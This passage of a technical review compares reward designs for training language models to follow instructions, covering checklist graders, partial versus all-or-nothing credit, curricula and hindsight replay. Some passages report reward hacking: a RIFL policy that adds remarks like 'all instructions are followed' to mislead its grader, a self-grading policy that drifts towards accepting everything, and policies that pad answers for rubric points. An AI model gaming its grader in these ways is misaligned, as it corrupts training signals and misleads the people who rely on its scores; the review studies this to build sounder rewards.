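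Correlated errors do the most harm on compliant responses. In the example above, if the grader always accepted all five items or rejected all five, the mean squared error would return to 0.10, and the checklist would have no advantage over one verdict. For the book list without authors, most of the error comes from partial credit, so even the strongest correlation that the error rates allow would raise the required false-pass rate only from 57% to 61%.

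Grading each item in a separate call may reduce the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason. Separate calls don't remove errors that come from the grader's tendencies, such as accepting partial compliance.

### Training with and without a checklist

Dash and colleagues tested the two rewards on a version of Cohere's Command R7B with extra supervised training in mathematics and code. The 56,339 training instructions use the same 25 types of requirement as IFEval, so exact checks could have graded all of them. The researchers used these checks only for evaluation and one comparison run, and all other rewards came from the model graders GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives scores after 500 steps of GRPO.

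| Reward | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 73.9 | 87.6 |
| Whole-response verdict, 20B grader | 80.8 | – |
| Checklist, 20B grader | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Whole-response verdict, 120B grader | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Checklist, 120B grader | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| Exact checks | 88.9 | 87.8 |

On IFEval, the checklist beat the whole-response verdict by 3.4 points with the smaller grader but trailed it by 0.6 points with the larger one. A score of 84% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 3.4-point lead is suggestive and the 0.6-point deficit is indistinguishable from noise. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting. Scores rose slightly in mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, so the checklist reward did no obvious damage elsewhere.

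To see whether the theory explained these results, they had both graders judge responses from the untrained policy and compared the verdicts with the exact checks. For the item verdicts, they used the true requirements as the checklist.

| | 20B, whole response | 20B, single items | 120B, whole response | 120B, single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant cases accepted | 47.7% | 87.3% | 55.2% | 86.0% |
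| Violating cases rejected | 66.2% | 71.7% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Youden's index | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Judging single items made the graders much better at recognizing compliance but hardly better at catching violations. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 71% of violations here, compared with over 98% of deliberate violations in the *SEQUOR* test.

For five items, the formula with these rates guarantees that the checklist improves on the whole-response verdict for failing responses that meet up to two items with the 20B grader, and up to one with the 120B grader. This agrees with the checklist's larger benefit for the smaller grader. But on responses that meet three or four items, the whole-response verdict is closer to the strict target with both graders, and the checklist still trained the better model with the 20B grader. Either the checklist's better recognition of compliant responses outweighed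 the partial credit, or partial credit helps training even though the theory treats it as error.

Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of the sampled responses satisfied a related condition, which requires only that partial credit not increase the average error. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because, at the measured rates, a failing response satisfies the condition only if it meets fewer than a tenth of its items, which for most lists means none.

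Acceptance rates for whole responses may also be low partly because a whole-response grader can reject a text for its content, which the exact checks ignore. In Dash and colleagues' example, the user wants two science fiction books and the response lists *1984* and *Brave New World*. The response passes every exact check, but a grader might reject it because the books are often classed as political fiction. That rejection counts as an error in the table, though it could still be useful in training. This could explain why training the policy on the 120B grader's whole-response verdicts worked so well despite an index of only 0.26.

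The experiment changes several things at once. The checklist reward splits the judgement and gives partial credit, but it also supplies the grader with DeepSeek-R1's reading of the instruction, which the whole-response grader doesn't see. (The next section compares partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring of the same list.)

### One score with the checklist in view

A grader can also read the whole checklist and give a single score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this with adding up separate verdicts on each item. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Language models used a reference answer to write a checklist for each prompt and labelled the items "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". The checklists averaged 7.5 items.

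In the summed version, GPT-4o-mini judged each item separately, and the reward was the weighted share of items satisfied. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In the single-score version, GPT-4o-mini read the entire list and rated the response from 1 to 10. A baseline used the same scale without a checklist.

The single score with a checklist gave the best results overall, with relative gains over the baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. Checklists written for each prompt did better than four generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, used for every prompt. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the grader what to look for, and that benefit is possible without a separate verdict on each item. A rating from 1 to 10 also gives some partial credit, unlike Dash and colleagues'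 whole-response verdict.

A newer medical test came out differently on the raw scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the two versions after 200 training steps:

| HealthBench version and scoring | Summed items | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| Professional, unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

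The policy trained on summed items wrote answers about twice as long as the one trained on a single score, and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9%. The report suggests this is because a grader giving one score stops raising it once further details no longer change its overall judgement, while a sum rises with every extra item. The developers chose the single score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a more serious form of the problem, in which a policy gets the main decision wrong and makes up the lost points by adding material that nobody asked for.

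These results may not carry over fully to instructions with explicit limits. A medical checklist can include many optional details, and covering more of them takes more words. In the product announcement, every item is a requirement and one is a 120-word limit, so a policy can't raise its score indefinitely by writing more.

Adjusting the checklist items' weights seems to matter less. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts without the category labels and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) likewise found that, with the items and verdicts held fixed, changing how they were weighted and grouped did not consistently improve evaluation.

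### Checklists against preference reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with preference reward models, using a different kind of training. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), starts with two responses to each of 130,000 real user instructions. Qwen2.5-72B scores each response 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. If a program can check the item, its result is averaged in as 0 or 100. The response with the higher weighted average across items is treated as the better one.

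RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. It trains on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. The policy doesn't generate new responses as it learns, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the policy would exploit the grader over a long run of GRPO.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are preference reward models, and the IFEval figure averages the benchmark's four scores.

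| Source of the preferences | IFEval | FollowBench, all requirements met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

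Only the checklist improved every score, but the title overstates the result. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of general helpfulness. The checklist's advantage is clearest on the first two benchmarks, where both reward models made the policy worse. It also doesn't hold for every starting model. When training began from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model given ordinary supervised training on the conversations met all the requirements on 55.8% of FollowBench prompts, compared with 51.7% for the model trained with RLCF.

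The row without a checklist uses the same grader and the same 25 samples, so it shows more directly what the checklist contributes. In one example, the user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without a checklist, the grader gave 100 points to both a good translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With separate questions about the language and the accuracy of the translation, it gave the good translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. The checklist version also used programs, but without them it scored 73.8% on FollowBench, compared with 70.3% for the grader alone.

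RewardBench tests how often a grader picks the preferred response. Skywork scored 89.9% in its harder chat category and the checklist scored 80.7%, but Skywork gave a worse training signal for following instructions.

### A better list or a better grader?

Dash and colleagues varied the author of the checklist and the grader separately. Here are the IFEval scores at step 200:

| Author of the checklist | 20B grader | 120B grader |
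|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Exact checks reached 87.2% at the same step. With the 20B grader, replacing the policy's own lists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points. With DeepSeek-R1's lists, moving to the larger grader added only 1.6 points. The larger grader helped much more with poor lists, perhaps because it was better at interpreting badly written questions.

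A checklist doesn't help if the grader is too weak. When a frozen copy of the untrained policy graded responses against DeepSeek-R1's lists, the score stayed at 73.8%. With the true requirements, imperfect grading lowered the score by at most 1.3 points compared with exact checks. When the 20B grader used DeepSeek-R1's lists, most of the remaining gap came from the lists, and longer training did not close it. That run was 4.8 points behind exact checks at step 200 and 4.7 at step 500.

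The other two projects also found that the source of the list matters. RLCF's preferred method collects responses of varying quality and has a model list the ways they could fail. In a manual review of 50 instructions, 90% of these items dealt with a single aspect of quality, versus 68% when the model saw only the instruction. Training on these lists gave 75.3% on FollowBench, compared with 72.8% for lists written from the instruction alone. Scores on InFoBench were about the same for both kinds of list.

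In a smaller medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained with checklists based on reference answers scored 35.9%, and one trained with human-written checklists scored 34.8%. Training with a grader that compared the response directly with the reference answer, without a checklist, gave 31.7%, so turning the reference answer into a checklist helped. Checklists written without reference answers gave 32.0%, practically the same as the direct comparison.

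Even human-written items can be unhelpful. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve a grader's evaluations, and that the items with a negative effect often overlapped with human-written ones.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that the weakest grader gained most from a checklist. With Qwen-7B as the grader, adding the checklist raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With Qwen-14B the score hardly changed, and with GPT-4o-mini it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason why weak graders might benefit. Without a rubric or reference, a grader has to work out the right answer itself, so its ability matters much more.

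### When the policy grades itself

Using the policy as its own grader would remove the need for a second model. Dash and colleagues call this version Soft-SVeRL. In its simplest form, which uses the same weights to generate and grade responses, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps.

The policy can raise its reward by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient grader, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two. In the book example, wrongly accepting the missing authors raises the reward from 0.8 to 1.0 without any change to the response. Eventually the grader accepts almost everything, and the rewards no longer separate good responses from bad ones. The frozen copy of the policy was just as weak a grader at the start but did not cause such a fall, at least in 200 steps, which suggests that the shared weights are the main problem.

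Dash and colleagues added several stabilizers:

- The model grades each item three or eight times, and the share of yes votes determines whether the item passes.
- It trains as a grader on examples with known labels.
- It also trains on its own recent responses, a technique called *replay*. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are yes and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. With three votes, that means three yeses or at most one.
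- A penalty discourages yes votes on responses that failed at least one item.

The penalty discourages even correct yeses. If the policy grades the water-filter announcement correctly, it rejects the item on the banned word and accepts the other five, and the penalty pushes down all five of those yeses. This may be why a lower weight on the penalty worked better.

| Stabilizers, all with labelled examples | IFEval after 100 steps |
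|---|---|
| Three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6 |
| The same, with replay | 76.3 |
| Eight votes, with replay | 77.0 |

The best run gained 3.1 points over the starting model. The differences between neighbouring rows are smaller than the standard error of a single score, so the ranking of the stabilizers is uncertain. These runs stopped after 100 steps, while the collapse took place over 400, so they don't show that the grader would stay reliable for longer. Every run also used labelled examples, so the method still depended on correct verdicts from outside the policy.

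## Should a response that meets most of the requirements earn a reward?

Sometimes it should, but researchers can't yet predict when. Two projects trained the same three models on the same set of about 17,000 instructions. One got better results by rewarding only full compliance, and the other by giving partial credit.

### Five ways to add up the verdicts

The all-or-nothing reward matches what many users need. If a website rejects announcements over 120 words, a 130-word text is useless however good the rest is. The policy also can't make up for breaking one requirement by meeting another. But hard instructions produce many silent groups, in which every response scores 0.

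The fractional reward lets the policy learn from those groups, but it also gives credit to responses that the user can't use. A blend, such as the average of the two rewards, gives some partial credit and adds a bonus for meeting every requirement.

*Importance weights* make some requirements count more than others. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to questions about images by the weighted share of items met, with the same categories as Gunjal and colleagues. *When Instructions Change* (2026) adjusts the weights as a conversation develops, giving more weight to a requirement the user has just changed. It also subtracts a penalty when a response still follows a requirement the user has withdrawn, because such a response could otherwise earn full marks.

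A *veto* cancels all credit when a response fails a critical item. Tian and colleagues apply one to "pitfalls", common mistakes that a response must avoid. The same rule could cover any essential requirement.

These rules can rank the same two responses differently. Response B uses the banned word "new" but meets the other five requirements. Response C passes all four exact checks but is slangy and full of jargon. If the water filter is a relaunch, "new" would mislead customers. The ban and the launch date could then be essential, with a weight of 1.0 each. The word limit and the bullet count could get 0.7 each, and the two soft requirements 0.3 each.

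| Rule | B | C | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Fractional | 0.83 | 0.67 | B |
| Blend, half of each | 0.42 | 0.33 | B |
| Importance weights | 0.75 | 0.85 | C |
| Weights, with a veto on essential items | 0 | 0.85 | C |

The weights reverse the ranking, but choosing them is a matter of judgement. If the two soft requirements each had a weight above 0.5, B would be ahead again. Gunjal and colleagues found that their own weights did no better than equal ones.

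A veto brings back part of the sparsity problem. If the policy meets each of the two essential requirements half the time, independently, three quarters of responses score 0. Every response would then score 0 in about 10% of groups of eight, compared with 88% when a response must meet all six requirements to earn any credit.

The blend behaves differently depending on whether anyone in the group succeeds. Here are the GRPO advantages for a group whose four responses meet six, five, four and three requirements:

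| Requirements met | Fractional | Blend | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1.34 | +1.70 | +1.73 |
| 5 | +0.45 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.45 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1.34 | −0.85 | −0.58 |

The blend makes the near miss less likely, as the all-or-nothing reward does. But if no response meets every requirement, the blended rewards are exactly half the fractional ones. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of one half, so the policy gets the same update as it would from the fractional reward.

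### RIFL

The paper that introduced Meta's AdvancedIF benchmark (He et al.) provides the best-known evidence for the all-or-nothing reward. Its training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), uses three copies of Llama 4 Maverick: one writes checklists, one grades responses and one is the policy.

They made the checklist generator by fine-tuning the model on several thousand prompts with expert-written checklists. They then compared its lists with expert lists for other prompts, using a language model to match items by meaning. Precision was the share of generated items that the experts had also written, and recall was the share of the experts' items that the generator found. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.639 to 0.790.

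The grader learned from human experts' verdicts on individual items, each with a written justification. It was first trained to imitate the verdicts and justifications on about 5,000 prompts, which raised its F1 score against human labels from 0.515 to 0.656. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. This raised its F1 score to 0.728, about level with o3-mini at 0.723.

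The policy was trained on prompts written by people, with generated checklists and the all-or-nothing reward. In early experiments, it learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. He et al. therefore added two items to every checklist. One requires the response to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. They report that these items solved the problem.

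The RIFL paper also reports that the policy exploited the original grader more than the fine-tuned one. Its evidence is an example rather than benchmark scores, so it isn't clear how much of RIFL's improvement came from the better grader.

The table shows the percentage of AdvancedIF prompts where the response satisfied every item. All three rewards were tested on Llama 4 Maverick, the model used for the main result.

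| Reward | Complex single-turn instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Blend, half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the average rose by 6.7 points. The policy also gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, another benchmark of long conversations, and 0.1 on IFEval, where it already scored 89.9%. The improvement on AdvancedIF is unlikely to come only from exploiting the training grader, because a different model, o3-mini, graded the benchmark.

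The comparison between rewards is less secure. The blend's published average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8, which would put it last. The published figure matches the blend's single-turn score, so it is probably a copying error.

The fractional row is also odd because it reverses the pattern in the rest of He and colleagues' results, where every model did better on single-turn instructions than on those from earlier turns. Its two numbers may be in the wrong columns. Swapping them wouldn't change the average, but if every prompt counts equally, it would increase the all-or-nothing reward's lead from 2.0 points to 5.0.

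He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did best because it trains the policy to meet every requirement, which is also the standard AdvancedIF uses to score responses. They add that grading errors on individual items may make the fractional reward noisier. This explanation is doubtful because averaging several verdicts usually reduces noise, as the theory of Dash and colleagues predicts.

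### Other comparisons of the two rewards

*Rubrics to Tokens* tested both rewards with ordinary GRPO as baselines for its own method. Zhang and colleagues, who described the problem of reward ambiguity, ran a similar pair of baselines. Both projects used HiR-16K, a set of 16,969 instructions that Zhang and colleagues assembled.

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewards on requirements that apply to parts of a response, such as a word count for every title. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, could write and run a small program to count things in each response.

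The last column of the table gives the all-or-nothing reward's average lead in percentage points. Each score is the share of prompts for which the response met every requirement.

| Comparison | Models trained | Scores on which all-or-nothing led | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFL | Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 3 | +4.5 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | 9 of 12 | +2.2 |
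| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | 4 of 21 | −0.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 0 of 8 | −2.1 |

### What could explain the disagreement?

Most of the evidence is against the idea that each reward does best on the metric it resembles. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, the fractional reward led on most or all of the strict scores. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the all-or-nothing reward also led on six of the nine scores that measure the share of requirements met.

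The starting success rate is a more plausible explanation, because an all-or-nothing reward gives little signal to a policy that rarely succeeds. Llama 4 Maverick, which began at 51.4% on AdvancedIF, did better with the all-or-nothing reward, while Wen and colleagues' models, which began at 5.2% and 7.2% on the group's own test, did better with the fractional one. But the two tests differ in difficulty, and the pattern doesn't hold within *Rubrics to Tokens*, where the all-or-nothing reward led by only 0.1 points on average for Qwen3-4B, which started strongest, and by 2.2 and 4.3 points for the two weaker models.

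Longer lists of requirements should also favour partial credit, because a model is less likely to meet every requirement. In Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' tests, the untrained model met all the requirements on fewer than 10% of prompts that had four. However, the fractional reward did better on Wen and colleagues' training instructions, which had 4.8 requirements on average, while results were mixed on HiR-16K, which has longer lists of about 7.2.

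The two projects that used HiR-16K provide the clearest test. Both evaluated three models on IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF (1,200 instructions that code can check). The all-or-nothing reward led on seven of the nine scores in *Rubrics to Tokens* and on none in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The starting models, training instructions and metric were the same, so none of the three explanations can account for this difference.

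The remaining possible explanations are the training setup and chance. Both projects averaged five evaluations for each score, but they appear to have trained only one model per reward, so a difference of about a point may be due to chance. When *Rubrics to Tokens* trained Llama-3.2-3B on the fractional reward, accuracy dropped sharply and the policy drifted far from its starting point. The paper attributes this to reward ambiguity, but ambiguity alone doesn't seem to cause a collapse, because Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with the same kind of reward and its IFEval score rose by 7.9 points.

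The algorithm could be part of the answer, though this is an inference. *Rubrics to Tokens* used GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group and can exaggerate small differences between fractional rewards. Zhang and colleagues adapted their main method from Reinforce++, which normalizes over a whole batch. If they also used Reinforce++ for their baselines, the fractional reward would have avoided that exaggeration.

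### When one requirement is much easier than another

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how partial credit can trap a policy. They analyse a simplified policy with one instruction, a fixed set of possible responses and exact gradients. Each response *y* has a score, called a logit, that determines its probability π(*y*). If the responses have nothing in common, the logit changes at the rate

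$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *r̄* is the policy's average reward. A common response with a mediocre reward can therefore gain faster than a rare one with a perfect reward.

Suppose 30% of the policy's announcements are near misses that lack only the beginner's explanation, 1% meet everything, and the rest have an average fractional reward of 0.5. The policy's average reward is about 0.605, which gives these rates:

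| Response | Fractional reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.30 × (0.833 − 0.605) = +0.068 | 0.30 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.003 |
| Full success | 0.01 × (1 − 0.605) = +0.004 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = +0.010 |

Under the fractional reward, the near miss gains about 17 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that if full success is rare enough at the start, the policy can then concentrate on the near miss and stay there arbitrarily long. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy moves directly towards full success.

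The proof assumes exact gradients, so even very rare responses affect the update, whereas GRPO can learn only from responses it samples. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight responses would contain a full success, so training with the all-or-nothing reward would also be slow.

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two requirements from IFBench. When one requirement was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. In some cases with unequal starting success rates, however, the policy quickly learned both requirements from partial credit and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

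### Credit for missing by a little

Partial credit can also distinguish a small violation from a large one. Wen and colleagues give each failed requirement a score *g* between 0 and 1, which falls as the violation grows. For a response that meets *m* of *n* requirements, the reward is

$$R = \frac{m + \bar g}{n}, \qquad g = e^{-3v}$$

where *v* is the size of the violation relative to the limit and *ḡ* is the average of *g* over the failed requirements (or 0 if there are none). If an announcement breaks only the 120-word limit, a text of 132 words has a *v* of 0.1 and earns 0.96, while a text of 240 words earns 0.84. Because *ḡ* stays below 1, no number of near misses can be worth as much as meeting one more requirement.

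That cap seems to matter. The table shows the percentage of prompts in Wen and colleagues' own test for which the model met every requirement.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Fractional | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Graded, without the cap | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Graded, with the cap | 15.3 | 19.6 |

Graded rewards also produced fewer ties within a group. For Qwen3-8B, however, simply averaging the graded scores did worse than the ordinary fractional reward.

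### Adding requirements one at a time

Starting training with instructions that have fewer requirements can make full success more common. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) builds such a curriculum from instructions with five requirements. Level 1 keeps the task and the first requirement, level 2 adds the second, and so on up to the full instruction. For the announcement, level 1 might require only fewer than 120 words, and level 2 would add the three bullet points.

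If the policy meets each requirement half the time, independently, an all-or-nothing reward would give the following results:

| Level | Chance of full success | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 78% |

The policy can learn from the early levels and succeed more often when it reaches the later ones. Ren and colleagues used partial credit at every level, so their results don't show how well the curriculum works with an all-or-nothing reward. Their reward averages the results of exact checks for hard requirements and probabilities from a small trained classifier for soft ones.

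The curriculum also produces training data for the classifier without human labeling. A response written after a requirement was added is labeled as complying with it, and one written just before is labeled as violating it. Some labels will be wrong, because a response can be formal, for example, before formality is required. The 7-billion-parameter classifier ran more than 100 times as fast as QwQ-32B but agreed less well with human rankings.

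With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 met every requirement in a larger share of prompts on all three main benchmarks. Removing the curriculum eliminated a large part of the improvement.

| Benchmark | Before training | Without the curriculum | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose scoring) | 61.7 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
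| FollowBench | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to sparser rewards without the curriculum. The shorter versions also add thousands of training prompts, which could explain some of the difference. The order of requirements could also introduce a bias, since the first requirement appears at all five levels and the last at only one.

### Replaying a failure as a success

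Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward and change the instruction after the policy has failed. Their method is called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). For each training instruction, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes six responses, and each gets 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.
2. The algorithm picks two failed responses. It scores each one by its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was while writing it, plus λ times the share of requirements met.
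3. It removes the broken requirements from the instruction, so the chosen response now meets everything that remains and earns 1.
4. The policy trains on the six original examples and the two rewritten ones.

The value of λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step, reaching about 263 after 100 steps. As it grows, the choice shifts from favouring varied responses to favouring ones that came close to full success.

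Response B earns 0 under the original instruction because it uses the banned word "new", but the same text earns 1 when the ban is removed. Since only the ban differs between the two prompts, the policy can learn that B failed because it broke the ban, which it can't learn from a fractional reward.

Here are the average shares of prompts fully met on seven benchmarks. The random version replays failures without the scoring in step 2.

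| Starting model | Before training | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

HiR beat both ordinary rewards on all seven benchmarks with every model. Replaying randomly chosen failures accounts for more than half of its lead over the all-or-nothing reward, so the rewriting matters more than the choice of failures. DeepSeek-V3.1 graded soft requirements in both training and evaluation, which could favour a policy that had learned what that grader tends to accept. But HiR also beat the all-or-nothing reward by 4.7 to 6.4 points on IFBench, which uses only exact checks.

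The method needs requirements that the algorithm can remove without spoiling the rest of the instruction, and Zhang and colleagues designed their dataset to provide them. Replay also can't supply a correct answer that the policy never writes. If every announcement the policy writes contains the banned word "new", it can learn that the ban makes those texts wrong, but it still has to find an acceptable announcement without the word.

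## Does adding a model grader to exact checks improve training?

Adding a model grader greatly improved training in one project and barely improved it in another, though both used the same training data. The possible gain depends on how well exact checks work alone, and they work well for hard requirements.

### Exact checks alone

Pyatkin and colleagues call their recipe IF-RLVR. They took prompts from the public training data of Tülu 3 and appended between one and six hard requirements to each. The requirements came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, and a list of known conflicts kept contradictory requirements out of the same prompt. Most of the runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The reward for a response is a weighted sum:

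$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the result of check *i*, and the designers set the multiplier *m<sub>i</sub>* and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. If neither varies between requirements, the policy gets the same advantages as it would from the fractional reward.

A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The table shows scores before and after training. The last two rows show runs that started from base models, which have no chat format and so have no "before" scores.

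| Starting model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 88.2 after | 54.1 after |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 87.8 after | 53.7 after |

(The paper's introduction gives an IFBench gain from 28.9 to 45.9 for Tülu, but in its tables the first number belongs to the finished Tülu 3 and the second to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.)

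The policy had trained on all of IFEval's requirement types, so the IFBench scores are better evidence of a general skill. The gain on IFBench was uneven. The Tülu model's score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on word-level requirements, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting. After training, the base models scored higher on IFBench than the chat models, perhaps because their prompt template made them reason before answering.

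Training on prompts with up to five or six requirements gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. Adding more types of requirement helped mainly on the benchmark they came from. When Pyatkin and colleagues started with their 29 new types and added IFEval's types in steps of five, the IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the IFBench score changed less. Leaving out the length or keyword requirements lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference.

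The range of numbers in the training requirements also matters. A policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a range wider than the tested one worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

The same checks are less useful for building preference pairs than as a direct reward. Pyatkin and colleagues paired responses that met every requirement with responses that broke at least one, and trained the Tülu model on these pairs with DPO. The DPO model scored 79.7 on IFEval, against 89.7 for GRPO on the same prompts. On IFBench the two were close, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO.

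Neither benchmark contains soft requirements, so these results can't show whether the policy got better at keeping a formal tone. The reward also doesn't measure how well the response answers the request, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) links this omission to reward hacking.

### VERIF: code and a reasoning model

In VERIF, Peng and colleagues combine the code's verdict on the hard requirements, *H*, with QwQ-32B's verdict on the soft ones, *S*. Each is 0 or 1, and the paper names two ways to combine them:

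$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{H + S}{2} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{product}} = H \times S$$

Multiplying the two verdicts gives the all-or-nothing reward. Averaging them also gives 0.5 to a response that passes only one. For the product announcement, B (which uses "new") and C (slangy and full of jargon) both get 0.5 from averaging and 0 from multiplying. A text that breaks all four hard requirements but has the right tone and a clear explanation gets the same scores.

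Even this small amount of partial credit gives the policy a signal much more often. Suppose the policy meets each of the six requirements half the time, independently. It then passes the hard verdict once in 16 responses and the soft verdict once in four. Multiplying the verdicts leaves 88% of groups of eight responses without a signal, while averaging them leaves about 6%. Most of the added signal concerns the soft requirements, because the soft verdict varies within 90% of groups and the hard verdict within only 40%. With averaging, this policy would mostly learn what the less reliable grader rewards.

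The advantage of multiplying is that a response that fools the model grader still earns nothing unless it also passes the exact checks. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of gate for training models to write code, setting the model grader's score to zero whenever the exact check fails so that partial credit can't reward a fatal error. Peng and colleagues chose averaging and did not publish a training comparison, so the effect of that choice on VERIF's results is unknown.

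The training data, VerInstruct, began as 25,000 existing pairs of instructions and responses. Llama-3.1-70B read each pair and wrote requirements that the response already met, which avoids most impossible combinations. A script added length requirements based on the length of the response. About 22,000 instructions remained after Peng and colleagues dropped those with fewer than two requirements. Length and keywords make up 22.3% of the requirements, and the other 77.7% concern format, content and style. (The paper's breakdown counts format as soft, though code can check some of it.)

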